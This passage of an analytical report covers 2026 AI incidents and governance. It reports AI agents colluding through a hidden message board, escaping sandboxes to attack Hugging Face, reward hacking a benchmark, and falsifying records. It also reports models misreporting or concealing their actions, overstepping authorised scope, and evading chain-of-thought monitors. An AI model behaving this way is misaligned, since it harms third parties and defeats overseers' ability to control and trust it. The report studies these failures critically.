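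| Discoverability: how easily can someone obtain it? | Low. Only the researcher and the developer know | High. Anyone can download it |

The model and prompt are the same in both columns, but the danger is much greater in the second. A developer therefore has to grade a jailbreak again whenever circumstances change, and can gain a lot by hearing about it early. Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

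Anthropic's outline gave no rule for combining the scores. Averaging them would rate the printer jailbreak fairly low on the first day, while using the highest score would rate it as serious from the start. The four criteria also don't measure how much depends on the target, though an attack on printers matters more if most of the country's hospitals own them. Anthropic did consider real damage in its description of the most severe class, which would include a jailbreak that attackers were using against power grids or banks.

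By Anthropic's tests, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on capability gain. The criterion closest to the officials' worry is breadth, meaning what else the same technique can do. But someone has to look for those other uses, and a developer has little incentive to look hard when it is grading a jailbreak of its own model.

### Testing before release

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, a week before Fable came out. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may choose those partners together with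 officials.

The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly avoids authorising a compulsory licence for new models. Ten days after the order, Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on one company, Anthropic. He did not technically break the order, because he relied on a different law. Officials accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the order, although agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme. A person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime".

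The order gave other developers reason to be cautious about releasing new models. On 26 June, according to Mayer Brown, another company limited its new model to a small group of partners at the government's request and shared their names with officials. A week later, Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold while the company held daily technical talks about releasing it.

In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to report security risks and to work with the government on releasing future models, Baran reported. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company failed to meet those commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised to give officials early access to its models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing.

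Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak within about two days of the release, so a month of government testing beforehand would have had a good chance of finding it first. Officials and Anthropic could then have argued about it before hundreds of millions of people had access. But the Congressional Research Service, which advises US legislators, said in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary scheme could fall short if a large developer declined to take part, the definition covered too few models, or the review was too short. Days before the shutdown, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model based on outside assessments, with protection against political favouritism, but his company received a private letter with no published standard.

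Agencies met their August deadline. A White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) added that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished. There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them. The reason for not telling the public what happens to a model that crosses the threshold is less obvious.

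The testing centre has meanwhile become weaker. CAISI is now called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some hope this will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear politics will shape its findings. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

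As of December 2026, the federal scheme for testing models before release is still voluntary, and outsiders can see very little of how it works. Company-run checks are also growing. On 3 December, the signatories of the White House accord, a voluntary safety pact from September, agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company will hire the auditor that monitors its own models.

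## The Hugging Face break-in and GPT-6 Astra, July to September 2026

Testing a dangerous model before release protects the public only if the developer can contain it during the test. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandboxes and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The public had no access to the model behind most of the attack, so limiting who could use it, as Anthropic had done with Claude Mythos Preview, would not have helped. OpenAI and its critics now had to ask whether a developer could safely run such a model even on its own machines.

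### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can write exploits. In each task, an agent must attack a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Developers use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. To measure its models' full ability, OpenAI left out the classifiers and several other protections that its customers' versions have.

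From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face. (METR is a research organisation that tests AI systems. It worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.)

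Most agents never found the message board, and about 500 of those that did took no part in the attack. But METR counted 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined in.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use with its safeguards on. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained limited internal data. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

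Anthropic and Meta also reported that models had escaped sandboxes during internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Britain's AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by models in its own hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

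### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another during training and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw examples in late May |
| 27 June | Probed the research network during an ExploitGym run | Staff traced an alarm to the test and advised that the run need not stop |
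| 4–7 July | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | Replaced the service, which erased the messages, and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Had no monitoring of the agents' reasoning on these tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Took control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers | Investigated an alert, began stopping the tests, and connected them with Hugging Face the next day |

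Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible on 20 July, after its investigation found stolen Hugging Face credentials. It asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

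Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Failing to act may be the more serious fault. OpenAI's staff had seen the message board in May and again in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what it was or why it mattered. Better alarms would not have fixed this, because the warning had to reach someone with the authority to act on it, as did the early complaint about Microsoft's Sydney.

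OpenAI has since changed its procedure for the most severe alerts. Responders must now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this rule had been in force in June and the alarm had counted as severe enough, the staff who let the test continue would have had to pause it unless they could show in that time that the alarm was false.

### What the agents were after

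Early accounts said the agents were looking for answers. Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

METR concluded in August that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how their test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But the published description of ExploitGym led them to expect a scorer that would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they began looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in their flags.

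OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the same account of the imaginary check. It classes the behaviour as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend. It names three other causes: the agents kept working on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted one another's goals.

Neither report attributes the attack to a wish to harm Hugging Face. The agents resemble the invented hospital system that broke through a supplier's firewall to finish a backup, except that their task was itself hacking. The lack of malice doesn't make the incident much less worrying, because many of the agents had recognised the problem. Both reports draw on the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. One agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and carried on. A second paused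 over the same doubt until another agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation.

METR concluded that the agents joined in because they expected the group's research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote that it would take no part.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. METR found falsified entries, all small and apparently experimental, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. In the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer rather than people. But investigators use the same records, so a successful forgery could have misled them too.

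### The test or the model

If mistakes in the test caused the break-in, OpenAI could prevent another by running better tests, but if the model was the cause, it might behave the same way elsewhere. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

The test was a bad one. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task, days of computing time and no good way to give up has little left to try except cheating. In a LessWrong discussion of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, some readers wanted developers to retire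 the test immediately.

The behaviour began in May on tasks unrelated to hacking. One agent was filling in a spreadsheet that depended on files it could not open, so it tried to get around OpenAI's controls to reach the internet. Another needed a missing file about proteins and left a note asking other agents for it. Complex cheating of this kind became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and the training then reinforced it.

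Two of OpenAI's later experiments help to separate the explanations. In one, adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, without changing the model, could reduce its tendency to attack nearby systems by a factor of more than 100. In the other, OpenAI tested different models under the same conditions, giving them the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra, the newer model that OpenAI was preparing for release, never did.

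Both the test and the model therefore mattered. Astra's result is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI designed the simulation after the incident and knew which behaviour it wanted to remove. A perfect score is also weak evidence about rare failures. A model that makes no attempt in 100 tests could still have a true rate of about 3%, or 600 of 20,000 agents.

OpenAI could also choose which safeguards to leave out. A classifier that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking, but a monitor that only alerts staff would not. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the work needs, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development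 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

### What outside reviewers could see

METR had unusually good evidence for an outside review. Its investigators read agents' original chains of thought, questioned nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. They accepted no fee, though OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

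But only three people did the work, over six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they reviewed came from the last week of it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted this limit. The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded. The investigators also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers.

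The amount of text was another problem, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens of ordinary English is about 750,000 words, or some 50 hours of reading. Even at that length, 1,300 transcripts would take three full-time readers more than ten years. METR therefore relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol to review them, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that the model had lied.

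OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. A LessWrong commenter still refused to call the review independent, since METR's access to the next incident would depend on OpenAI's goodwill. METR partly conceded this in a footnote, writing that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgment calls about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions.

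The reviewers could establish what the agents did that week and, with less certainty, why, but they did not see enough to judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it. Nearly everything known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. It was candid to publish them, but outsiders can't check whether the list is complete.

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be allowed to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

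Congress, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Australia have opened investigations. Congressional committees and the FTC can legally demand documents, whereas METR could only ask for them.

### What "Critical" means

Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but it is from the same family as one of the models that misbehaved in July. On 19 July, agents running on that unreleased model regained administrator control over a shared service inside OpenAI, then took over a cluster of research computers. OpenAI stresses that the model differed from Astra in the later stage of training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour.

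OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, classified Astra as Critical for hacking ability. This is the higher of two levels in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, and no earlier model had reached it. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them, without human help.
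- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when somebody gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It found unknown flaws in each and combined them into complete attacks. In the browser attack, it escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. This result is stronger evidence of danger to real users than Anthropic's best-known test of Mythos Preview, which involved only one of a browser's layers of protection, but it comes from OpenAI's own testing.

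OpenAI describes a model as High, the lower level, if it could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and as Critical if it could open new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires them during development for a Critical model, "irrespective of deployment plans". The rule therefore covers an unreleased model, such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack, if it reaches the Critical level. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

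This requirement leaves a gap, because a model acquires its abilities during training but the developer learns about them only by testing it. By the time anyone classifies the model as Critical, it may have been running for weeks under weaker controls, and the tests involve switching off some safeguards. A developer can reduce this gap by testing often during training and tightening controls as soon as it suspects a model has crossed the threshold.

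### The pauses in training

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it suspected the model might be dangerous. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, which the company had concluded the night before. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place.

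On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a broader pause. After the Hugging Face incident, it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and the agents had learned to cheat during it. OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research network and extend its monitoring.

It kept its largest planned run of this training on hold longer, until 28 August, two days after publishing its report on the incident. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

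These pauses were partial, since OpenAI continued smaller-scale training throughout. They had a clearer purpose than the delay of GPT-2 in 2019, when nobody could name a change that would make release safe. In 2026 OpenAI had specific fixes to make, such as isolating the test machines from the internet, and could restart work as it made them. But OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and judged for itself whether it had met them.

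### A release divided by function

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it went first to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to get access "in the coming days".

OpenAI gave access to Astra for advanced hacking work on a separate, slower schedule. Only a small group of testers had this access at first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the standard version refuses such tasks, including requests to write an exploit that only proves a flaw is real. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

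OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages by size, and Mythos Preview went only to selected partners. With Astra, most customers got the model early but with some of its abilities blocked. This lets far more people benefit from its general skills, but the model behind the standard version can still do what OpenAI wants to prevent. Claude Fable 5, released in June, carried the same risk.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's classifiers and account checks could also catch the attacker. But refusals alone could not have prevented a persistent attacker from using a Critical ability.

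Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also slow or stop harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

### Was the release consistent with the classification?

OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model rated Critical if safeguards reduce the risk enough, and OpenAI argued that Astra's safeguards did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security limits and staying within its authorised task. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by Sol. On these figures, replacing Sol with Astra could make each task safer. The total number of incidents might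 not fall, however, if Astra did twice as much work, and its greater skill could make each incident worse.

The same overview contains the best argument for caution. OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, because it had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to write anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in tests without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage unnoticed.

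OpenAI pointed out that these results came mainly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke fewer rules overall. This is a fair but partial answer, because monitoring is the second layer of defence and matters most when alignment, the first, has failed. If a model can hide poor behaviour, the evidence that it is well aligned is also weaker, since some of that evidence comes from reading its reasoning.

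On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than its current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a revision was under way. Two weeks later the company justified Astra's release under the existing version. The release was consistent with those rules, but OpenAI no longer considered them sufficient for what was coming. Waiting for the revision would have left defenders without a useful tool, though OpenAI could have given them Astra through Daybreak Blue in the meantime.

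On 29 September, after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and are meant to handle all kinds of tasks. An agent that runs all day has more time and more connections it could use to do harm than a chatbot that answers one question, so within a month the September safeguards had to cover more risks.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a METR investigator writing in a personal capacity called the July attack "a major warning shot" and feared it might be the last such warning. OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot" and promised to slow down whenever its protections were insufficient. It paused training again in September and cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

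## GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn 2026: cancelled, and the staff dispute that followed

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. It had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of what people might do with it, but vetting customers would not have helped with GPT-6.1 Astra because its faults were in the model's own behaviour.

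### What the model did better and worse

GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complicated jobs without help, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. It was also less likely to stop before finishing a task, which OpenAI calls laziness.

Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model did not always tell users accurately what it had done, and that it was more deceptive in this way than its predecessor. It also took actions that users had not authorised. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it could carry on without asking and use outside tools or services even when that might be unsafe.

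Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. For example, an agent asked to update a sales report might need a file on a server it can't open. A lazy agent would give up, while an overreaching one would find a colleague's password and fetch the file. A good agent would look wherever it has permission and then ask the user. Training that rewards only finished reports will favour the overreaching agent.

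Unauthorised actions are worse when an agent also misreports them, because users can often undo the ones they hear about. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 unauthorised actions in 100,000 tasks and conceals 5% of them, or 50. A new version that takes twice as many and conceals 20% would hide 400. Jain's statement gave no real figures, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short.

Jain also told reporters that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) adds that Jain promised to keep the model safe during the company's own testing too. A higher bar for release makes sense for misuse, since release gives more criminals access to the model, but it makes less sense for overstepping and concealment. Those faults could do more damage inside the company, which may give its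 own model longer tasks and access to its servers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, ran mostly on a model OpenAI never meant to release.

Days before the cancellation, OpenAI had paused training of its most powerful models because an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. The company treated the two decisions as separate. It kept GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, which comes from the first and usually most expensive stage of training, for future versions of GPT-6. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the problems and then use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour. This training can only reward what the graders can detect, so if the model hides an unauthorised action well enough to fool them, it will learn to hide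 such actions. Finding the cause therefore matters more than adding training.

The next day OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price, so customers lost less than the headlines suggested.

### Who should make the decision

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, an article for the AI newsletter Transformer, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for the cancellation but found it "incredibly worrying" that the company was the one deciding. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models, and it had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. It also had money at stake, since some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic and a less careful competitor could take advantage of any delay. Jackson wanted a law allowing governments to assess models and decide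 whether they are safe enough to release.

Jackson expected some people to call the cancellation a publicity stunt, as critics had with GPT-2 and Mythos Preview. But investors had been reacting badly to news about model safety, and OpenAI made its announcement the day before its annual developer conference, when it would normally want a new model to show.

A reader commented under the article that only OpenAI could decide not to release the model, because OpenAI had created it. CBS News reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also thought companies should manage any safety risks themselves.

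A better argument than ownership is that OpenAI had the evidence, since it had run the tests and knew what it had changed since the previous version. A government office would have needed time to learn what the company's safety team already knew, and the federal testing centre has a small budget.

A developer can share its evidence, and its own tests may miss something. In the simulation OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack, GPT-6 Astra never went after the tempting targets nearby. On the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Britain's AISI published results from its own simulations. With OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off, GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, as The Next Web reported.

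The simulations differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but OpenAI's results alone would have been far too reassuring. AISI noted that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, still found the behaviour concerning because the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

OpenAI's knowledge of its own model is a good reason to let the company refuse a release. Jackson mainly objects to letting it approve one alone. A law could require approval from both the developer and an outside reviewer. If each wrongly approves one dangerous model in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous model in a hundred will get through. But if each also wrongly rejects one harmless model in ten, together they will block 19% of harmless models. Their mistakes also won't be independent if the reviewer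 relies on the developer's tests.

According to the Associated Press, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on 29 September in which each company promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that nobody can enforce it in court. The auditors may let outsiders see evidence that only the developer had before, but they cannot use the accord to stop a company from releasing a system.

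### GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, to paying customers on 17 November. The company had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers "blocker deception", in which a model is not honest about what blocked its work. In two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than before to not mention an obstacle such as a missing file, as Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026) reported. OpenAI added instructions to its programming tool, Codex, that reduce these omissions, and said it was still investigating.

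This looks much like one of the reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been milder in the new model, or OpenAI may have thought it acceptable once the model stayed within its scope. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem or relaxed its standard without the cancelled model's scores.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card, the blogger thezvi picked out two other admissions. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests, which thezvi took as a sign that OpenAI was losing ground. The concern is reasonable, since a good score means less if the model behaves well partly because it has noticed the test. But outsiders know about these problems only because OpenAI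 disclosed them in the system card.

OpenAI was under competitive pressure at the time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days that month, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). This fits Jackson's argument about incentives, though the timing alone doesn't prove that pressure changed OpenAI's decision.

### What the staff told Axios

On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), which described a dispute inside both companies. Mills cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates and wrote that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests.

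Employees were worried partly because more capable models get better at cheating during reinforcement learning. Researchers look for cheating in a model's chain of thought, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

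An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. In Mills's report, neither spokesperson denied that the debate was taking place.

Two dozen people connected to two competing companies are unlikely to have invented the same dispute, so their accounts are enough to establish that one exists. But the accounts don't show how many employees share the worry, because worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. If the companies had 10,000 employees between them and only 2% were worried, a reporter could still find two dozen sources among those 200 people. Readers also can't tell which sources had tested the models themselves and which had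 heard about them from colleagues.

Staff have obvious reasons to stay anonymous, such as keeping their jobs. Anthropic had also just gone public, so a warning from a named employee could affect the share price. (The shares fell below their initial price for the first time on the morning Mills's article appeared, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*, though that doesn't show that the article caused the fall.)

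Published evidence also supports some of the claims. The GPT-6.2 system card describes a model that can sometimes evade monitoring, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported incidents involving internal models. Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026) recounts several. OpenAI told one model to share its results on Slack. The model instead spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment, then posted a proposed code change publicly on GitHub. Anthropic's models exploited software flaws and submitted real online forms. Anthropic reported that the effects were limited, but warned that a model can exceed its instructions even when each step looks harmless.

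These reports are good evidence that the companies' control is imperfect. The public has only the anonymous accounts as evidence for the stronger claim that the newest models may be impossible to contain. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wanted the public to hear from the employees directly. If they testified to Congress, legislators could ask each of them what he or she had seen.

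### Keeping the strongest models inside

Mills reported debate about whether to keep frontier models for internal use and whether to stop training new ones. Some people favoured a compromise in which the companies would offer outsiders limited products for fields such as science or mathematics. Ta Nea stressed that these were ideas under discussion, and neither company had made an official decision.

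| Option | Who gains | Who can inspect the model | What danger remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer, which keeps its best research tool to itself | Its staff, and outsiders it invites | Whatever the model does inside the company, and theft of the weights |
| Narrow products | The developer, and customers in the chosen fields | Customers as well, but only through the product | The same, plus users who get around the product's limits |
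| No further training | People a stronger model would have harmed, and competitors who carry on | The same people as now | Existing models, and new ones from competitors |

Restricting a model to internal use works well against misuse, because criminals can't jailbreak a model they can't access. The developer can still use it to study safety or find flaws in important software, and can release it later.

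Restricting a model to internal use does very little to prevent loss of control. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face attack is the clearest evidence for this. In passages of the GPT-6.2 system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI considers how a model that helps with AI research could do harm by altering test results, putting flaws into research software or misleading researchers about their experiments. The work might look ordinary and cause no immediate damage, yet weaken the safety measures of later models. GPT-6.1 Astra's habit of misreporting what it had done would therefore matter more inside OpenAI than at most of its customers.

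The developer would also gain power over everyone else. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for self-improvement. OpenAI compares the effect on AI research to giving every researcher a very capable assistant engineer, according to Infobae. A company that kept a still better model to itself could use it to build the next one, while universities, governments and smaller competitors worked with older models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to see a danger here too. In a post on 25 November, he wrote that some systems may need limits on their autonomy, including those that help to develop more capable versions of themselves, Business Standard reported.

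Outsiders would have fewer ways to find out what was going wrong with a model kept internal. Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model. Microsoft learned about Sydney's hostility from its users. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers' agents use tools, much as it does internally, so a public release gives it evidence from a far wider range of tasks. An internal model would have no customers, and its developer could decide whether to publish anything about it or let AISI test it.

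The companies would also lose a lot of business. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that from 20 April to 22 November, weekly requests to the company's frontier models rose 3.5-fold per active business user, while all requests rose only 1.4-fold. OpenAI was studying its own customers, but the figures help explain why some employees doubt that executives would stop selling their best models.

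Keeping a dangerous model internal is therefore reasonable as a temporary measure, as long as outsiders can inspect it and the developer secures it at least as strictly as a public model. Otherwise, the company would keep the benefits while the rest of the world still bore much of the risk.

### Narrow products, or no new models

A narrow product could give the public some of the benefit without general access. In an extreme example, OpenAI's unreleased model helped to write proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems, and readers got the results without using the model. Most other work from a secret model would be harder to check than a proof, so customers would have to take more of it on trust.

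Products that let customers type their own requests are harder to limit, because a jailbreak can defeat the safeguards. Anthropic accepted that risk again on 9 November, when it released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2, with fewer safeguards, to verified organisations. Narrow products also leave the full model running inside the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that researchers warn even internal testing and use carry risks.

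Ending the training of new models would address the problem before a dangerous model exists. OpenAI's pause in September showed that a developer can stop for weeks to make a specific repair. But addressing the concerns of employees who doubt that anyone knows how to control the next models would require a pause with no fixed end, and a company that stopped alone would mainly lose customers to its competitors. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have each proposed limits for the whole industry instead.

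### The nonprofits' lawsuit

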